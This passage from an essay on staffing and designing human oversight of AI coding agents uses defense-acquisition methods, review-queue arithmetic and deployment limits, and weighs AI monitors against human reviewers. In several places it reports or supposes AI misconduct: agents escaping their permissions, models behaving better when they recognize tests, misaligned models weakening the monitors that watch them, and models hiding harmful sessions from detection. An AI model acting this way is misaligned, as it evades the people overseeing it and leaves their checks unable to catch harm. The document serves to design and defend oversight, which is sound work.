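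However, a company has a reason to promise less when its promises are enforceable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out how the company's practices match the California and EU rules, while its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further than the law requires. Calvin, as reported by Mowshowitz, charges that Anthropic's equivalent legal document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. A strict oversight requirement is most likely to appear in a document the state cannot enforce.

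The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would pay the hypothetical team's reviewers for about six weeks. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports.

The US federal government also has a framework for AI companies, but the White House has kept it secret. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* argues that if the government published the text, outside experts could improve the rules and help check whether companies follow them. Secrecy might be reasonable for some details, such as how to detect an attack, but a reviewer at an AI company can't report a breach of a rule they haven't seen.

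### Large customers

A customer with a large enough contract could make oversight a condition of signing. For example, a bank that wanted to license the invented developer's coding agent might refuse to sign without seeing the reviewers' latest test results. The bank would have reason to care about those results, because an agent that quietly damaged the developer's code could also damage the product.

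Customers mostly care about how a model performs in their own work. They buy the released product, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for months. A customer that refuses to buy also withholds only its own business, so the developer loses little unless that customer is very large or others follow.

Of an AI developer's customers, governments are the most like a defense buyer, and they already have staff who know how to write and test requirements. But the Pentagon's pathway for buying software doesn't require a plan for human oversight of AI.

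A government may also want a supplier to be less strict. Early in 2026, the Department of War, the customer with the most experience of writing human-performance requirements, was using its buying power to remove restrictions on Claude. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei counts this dispute among the decisions that cost his company money for the sake of safety.

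## Planning oversight when a model's abilities are not known in advance

Someone has to write an oversight requirement before the developer knows exactly what its new model can do, no matter who enforces it. This is a serious reason to doubt that HSI, a process designed for ships and missiles, can work for AI. Models differ from weapons in four relevant ways, and each weakens a different part of HSI.

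### Abilities that appear after training

A navy decides what a destroyer is for before construction starts, but an AI developer discovers some of a model's abilities only by testing it. The tests themselves can be dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) observed that some of the riskiest behavior can emerge during pre-release testing. In October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

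Mission analysis and function analysis, the steps in which engineers list what a system will do, are less reliable when a model's abilities are not known in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. If the list has gaps, engineers may also miss some critical tasks.

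Engineers can start from what the agents will have access to, rather than what the model will be able to do. Before training, nobody may know whether a model will be able to attack a payment system, but the company can decide whether its agents will be connected to one. For everything the agents can reach, engineers can ask what the worst outcome would be, who would notice it and who could stop it. This method is incomplete because agents may escape their limits, as OpenAI's did in July, so engineers should also examine what agents could reach one step beyond their permissions.

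Weapons are also less predictable than the comparison with a destroyer suggests. A committee of the US National Research Council studied how complex projects should plan for their users. In the chapter *The System Development Process* of its report, *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007), the committee argued that engineers cannot specify the best interfaces and ways of working in advance, because these emerge from prototypes and use. Models are much less predictable than warships, but the difference is one of degree.

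### Models that last only months

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), and had planned to launch its successor in October. NuScale's control room operators trained for 19 weeks before their validation test. A developer that trained its reviewers for that long before testing them could replace the model before the test was finished.

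Rapid model replacement undermines training and validation. Instead of one long validation, the developer could run a short test after every major change and use the test's trace to decide which parts to repeat. Longer training should concentrate on skills that carry over between models, such as reading a session critically and escalating when in doubt. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* raises another problem, that the monitor may lag behind the model it watches.

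The National Research Council's committee suggested dividing work between two teams when change is rapid. The first team builds the current version to a fixed plan and accepts only changes that the designers anticipated or that the project cannot survive without. The second works out what unexpected changes mean for the next version and has new plans ready when the first team finishes. At the invented developer, most reviewers would work on the current model while three or four people prepared test cases and training for its successor.

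Frequent replacement has one advantage for oversight, because the developer can correct a bad review tool within months.

### Work that reviewers cannot judge

Testers need to know the correct answers to score reviewers. If nobody at the company can tell whether an agent's new training method is sound, testers can't judge whether a reviewer was right to approve it, so they can't measure whether reviewers meet the human-performance requirement. Testers can partly get around this by seeding cases with known flaws, but they can only insert flaws they have thought of.

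Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add.

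Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy similar to a thesis defense. An independent auditor picks a significant piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together they must thoroughly understand its design and how it works, and be familiar with its main findings. They do not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can reliably do that. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

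The researchers know of no published scheme that makes continued development depend on such a demonstration, and they have not yet tested their own. People who understand a piece of work can still overlook a well-hidden flaw in it. But a comprehension audit reveals when reviewers have approved work they don't understand, which a count of completed reviews would not show. In the invented team, an examiner could pick a closed alert and ask the reviewer to explain what the agent did and why it was harmless.

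If careful reviewers still cannot judge a kind of work, the developer has to return to function allocation. It could require agents to submit smaller changes, or not assign them that work.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a missile, a model may notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes frontier models as increasingly able to do this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

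If agents are more careful during a trial than in normal use, verification of the model becomes less reliable, and so does any staffing forecast based on its behavior in tests. The agents will raise few alerts in the trial, and the developer will hire too few reviewers. The test of the reviewers is less affected because testers choose recordings of finished sessions for it, so the agents cannot change their behavior in response to the test.

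The developer can replace part of the laboratory evidence with a limited period of real use, measuring how often agents raise alerts during ordinary work. It should also keep some evidence the model has not learned to control. In a post about AISI's research, Taylor recommends that developers leave their most informative and fragile monitoring signals out of training, so that those signals can still serve as an independent check.

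### Committing money in stages

The National Research Council's committee recommended the incremental commitment model, in which a project spends a little, gathers evidence about its risks, and decides whether to spend more. The committee based the model on five principles: finding a plan that everyone whose cooperation matters can accept, letting the design and the commitment grow together, expecting to repeat the cycle, working on requirements and solutions at the same time, and giving the riskiest parts the most attention.

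Each phase begins with a commitment review. At the more demanding reviews, the project team must supply evidence from models, simulations or prototypes that its plans are feasible and fit together. Experts receive this evidence before the meeting, and the team must treat any missing evidence as a risk and plan for it. The people funding and using the system then decide how to respond to the risk. They can skip the next phase of analysis if the risk is negligible, proceed if it is acceptable, send the project back if the risk is serious but the team can address it, or reduce or stop the project if the risk is too great.

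A 2009 slide presentation by the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering compares the alternative, committing everything at once, to roulette, because a program bets on a number, such as one value of a key performance parameter, and waits. The Navy made this kind of bet with its early plan for a destroyer crew of 95. The committee compared its own model to poker, in which players pay a little more each round to see more cards.

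The model also changes how a developer would write requirements. Where people do not yet understand the trade-offs, the committee preferred a range of acceptable values to a single figure. Its example was a hasty requirement for a one-second response that rules out cheaper components, when later trials show that four seconds is enough. But the committee wanted precise requirements wherever vagueness is dangerous, including for the interfaces of safety-critical systems, and it warned against putting off fixes for shortfalls in such systems until the next version.

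An AI developer could combine the two by setting the required result early and deciding later how to achieve it. Before training, the developer in the example might require its monitor and reviewers together to catch at least half of all harmful sessions. It could set the reviewers' own threshold after measuring the monitor's performance.

The evidence that this development model works is thin. The committee looked at 20 government software projects that expert panels had chosen as the best of 2002 to 2005. Fourteen explicitly worked on requirements and solutions at the same time, 14 developed their systems in stages, and 12 used risk to guide their activities. Without a comparable group of failed projects, we can't tell whether these practices contributed to success. The committee also cited more than 50 online services at the University of Southern California that used an earlier version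 of the method. Of these, 92 percent satisfied their users on time, but a delay in an online service is much less serious than a safety failure in a weapon.

The Army used a related method in Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, sensors and weapons that RAND (2012) calls the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned. In 2008, GAO reported that the Army planned to commit to producing parts of the system before it had key information about them. The program was canceled in 2009. Staged commitment is supposed to prevent what the Army was planning to do, so the failure is weak evidence against the idea. It does suggest that dividing a project into stages achieves little if funding continues without the evidence to justify it.

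### A schedule for the alert-review team

The hypothetical developer can apply this before it trains its next model. It doesn't know how much staff will use the new agents, how often the agents will raise alerts or how long reviews will take, so it forecasts a range. The figures are invented, and the staffing numbers use the earlier assumptions and don't allow for leave or training.

| Forecast | Sessions a day | Alerts a day | Minutes per review | People on duty | Employees |
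|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 million | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle | 2 million | 400 (1 in 5,000) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| High | 4 million | 1,600 (1 in 2,500) | 20 | 134 | 187 |

The high forecast is about 30 times the low one, but if the three quantities vary independently, they are unlikely to reach their extremes together. If each range also has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, a standard calculation gives a 90 percent range of roughly 8 to 67 people on duty. The real range is probably wider, because a more capable model is likely to attract more use and take on longer tasks.

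The developer cannot wait for a better forecast. If hiring and training reviewers takes three months and training the model takes four, the developer has to start recruiting within the first month of model training to have reviewers ready when it ends. It therefore hires for the middle forecast and prepares to limit the agents' use if that forecast turns out to be too low.

| Decision point | Evidence | If the evidence is good | If it is poor |
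|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Staffing forecasts and a list of what the agents can reach | Fund the middle forecast and start recruiting | Plan narrower use |
| Capability checkpoints during training | A closed trial of 50,000 sessions with an intermediate version | Hire to the new estimate | Improve the monitor or the review tool, then repeat the trial |
| Before internal deployment | The 61-case reviewer test, with sessions from the new model, and a test of the monitor | Allow 200,000 sessions a day | Keep the model out of internal use |
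| During internal use | Waiting times and weekly scores on seeded cases | Raise the limit in steps to 2 million | Lower the limit |
| After each major change | The tests that the change affects | Keep the current limit | Restore the old version or return to 200,000 |

The checkpoint trial gives only a rough estimate of the alert rate. At one alert in 5,000 sessions, 50,000 sessions would produce about ten alerts, and the true rate could be from half to nearly twice the observed one. The model will also change before training ends. Limited internal use gives a much better estimate, since ten days at 200,000 sessions a day would produce about 400 alerts from real work, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percent.

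The committee expected a project's commitment to grow by a factor of 2 to 10 over its early reviews, and possibly by far more when the finished system goes into use. For a model, the equivalent increase comes with internal deployment. Starting deployment with a tenth of the planned sessions spreads that increase over several decisions.

The developer can calculate the limit directly:

daily session limit = review minutes available per day ÷ (minutes per review × alerts per session)

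Twenty-five reviewers on duty provide 6,000 minutes of review time a day at 80 percent utilization. With 15-minute reviews and one alert in 5,000 sessions, the limit is 2 million sessions a day. If reviews take 20 minutes, the limit falls to 1.5 million, and if alerts also become twice as common, it falls to 750,000. Under this formula, engineers could raise the limit by making the monitor less sensitive, so the developer should not allow a new setting until it has measured how many harmful sessions the monitor still catches.

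Two recent papers support a limit of this kind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when people can easily produce more material than reviewers can handle, and recommends restricting how much enters the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. The developer therefore needs a measurement that triggers the limit before an accident happens.

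Waiting time is one such measurement. About 5 percent of alerts already wait more than 45 minutes on an ordinary day, so the limit might tighten when that share passes 10 percent. But tired reviewers can keep a queue short by skimming, so the developer also needs a minimum score on the 20 cases it seeds each day. Suppose the limit tightens after any week in which reviewers catch fewer than 119 of the 140 seeded cases. A team that catches 90 percent on average would trigger this by chance in about 2 percent of weeks, while a team that had slipped to 80 percent would trigger it in about 90 percent of weeks.

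Software should apply the limit automatically, because a manager who has to slow colleagues' work just before a deadline can easily find a reason to wait another week.

### Should AI monitors replace most human review?

At the largest developers, AI already does most of the reviewing. Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation organization Apollo Research estimate from the companies' figures that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and about one in a million of all transcripts. At 15 minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take 25,000 hours a week, or about 1,250 employees on the invented team's schedule.

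An automated reviewer can read every session instead of a sample, and does not get tired. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns decisions by government agencies, points out that an AI overseer could also compare cases and notice gradual changes that no individual reviewer would see. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI agents leave far more extensive records than human workers do, and that people would not accept being monitored so continuously. If AI takes over routine research, researchers could also spend more time on oversight.

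Adding a person may make the result worse. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. That average covers many kinds of task, so it may not hold for alert review. A developer can test this by giving the same seeded cases to the AI reviewer, to people, and to both together. If people often overrule the AI when it is right, the developer could let them escalate alerts that the AI would close, but require a second opinion before they close one that the AI rated serious.

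The main argument against relying on AI monitors is that they may fail together with the models they watch. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a circular dependence in which AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, so a misaligned model could weaken its own supervision. It also questions whether human review can grow as fast as AI output, so hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem.

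EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes how oversight could fail. People need help from AI to keep up with AI, and they can trust that help only while they are able to catch and correct uncooperative behavior. If they fall behind and can no longer do this, they lose the help they were using to keep up.

AISI's report *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, bears on how soon that might happen. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. They concluded that current methods largely worked but depended on features of today's models that were likely to erode. For example, many models reason in readable text, which gives monitors their most informative evidence. If future models reason in a form that people cannot read, monitors would have to rely more on what the models do. Experts disagreed about whether watching actions and blocking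 suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor and colleagues identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken and judged that newer methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, were not mature enough to compensate.

By December, AISI had measurements from its own tests of models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the primer, monitors can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, but many of the techniques are new and their limits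 are poorly understood.

A staffing forecast could look correct even if the monitor were missing more harmful sessions. Nearly all of the invented team's alerts are false alarms, so if a new model hid its harmful sessions well enough to halve the monitor's detection rate, reviewers would still see about 400 alerts a day. This is why AISI's researchers want developers to state which properties their safety arguments depend on and to forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise, as Taylor puts it, the arguments may "silently expire".

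Advocates of AI review are right that AI should do the first reading, since no company could hire enough people to read tens of millions of transcripts a week. But AISI finds that the reliability of AI monitors is under pressure, and a developer with no human reviewers would have to rely on other AI systems to detect when the monitors had stopped working. People should therefore read far fewer transcripts and spend more of their time on work that gives the company independent information.

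### Sizing the work left for people

Suppose the invented developer adds an AI reviewer that reads all 400 alerts and passes the most worrying tenth to people. People then have four jobs, and only the work of reviewing those alerts grows with the number of sessions.

| Human task | What determines its size | Employees at 2 million sessions | Employees at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the alerts passed on | 40 alerts a day at first, an hour each | 14 | 56 |
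| Check alerts that the AI reviewer closed | The error rate to rule out; 100 checks a day | 9 | 9 |
| Set standards and test the monitors | Four major changes a year | 5 | 5 |
| Decide whether to stop | One person with authority at all hours | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 33 | 75 |

A team that read every alert itself would still have to set standards, test its monitor and decide when to stop, so it would need 45 employees at first and 150 after use quadruples. The AI reviewer therefore reduces the staff by only about a quarter at first, and by half after the growth. A developer that expects to dismiss most of its reviewers immediately has probably not planned for checking the AI's work.

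To be 95 percent confident that the AI reviewer wrongly closes fewer than one alert in 1,000, people must check 2,995 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no serious case. At 100 a day, that takes a month. If the checkers recognize only 90 percent of serious cases, they must check about 3,330 alerts. Even at an error rate of one in 1,000, the AI reviewer would close a serious alert about every three days, so the developer might want a stricter standard and a larger sample.

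Harmful sessions that the monitor never flagged are too rare to find by sampling. If one unflagged session in 100,000 were harmful, people would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including one. The developer has to run simulated attacks instead. With 300 attacks, it can measure a detection rate of around 60 percent to within about six percentage points. If each attack takes four hours to prepare and check, four rounds a year would occupy three people. The other two people in that group would decide which behavior counts as serious and how many misses the developer can tolerate. Their workload depends on how often the models change and how often agents do something new.

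The number of people needed to intervene depends on how many hours they must cover. Staffing one post around the clock takes five people, even if they stop something only twice a year. Pistillo and colleagues write that people at frontier companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but expect companies to start handing these to AI as well. It can also be less clear who may stop the use of a model than who may start it. Help Net Security reports that public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no role that can end that use.

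To keep these people in practice, the hypothetical developer could hold a monthly drill without warning the person on duty, who would have to decide on incomplete evidence and actually shut down a group of low-priority sessions. The drill would also test whether the stop command still works after the latest change to the agents.
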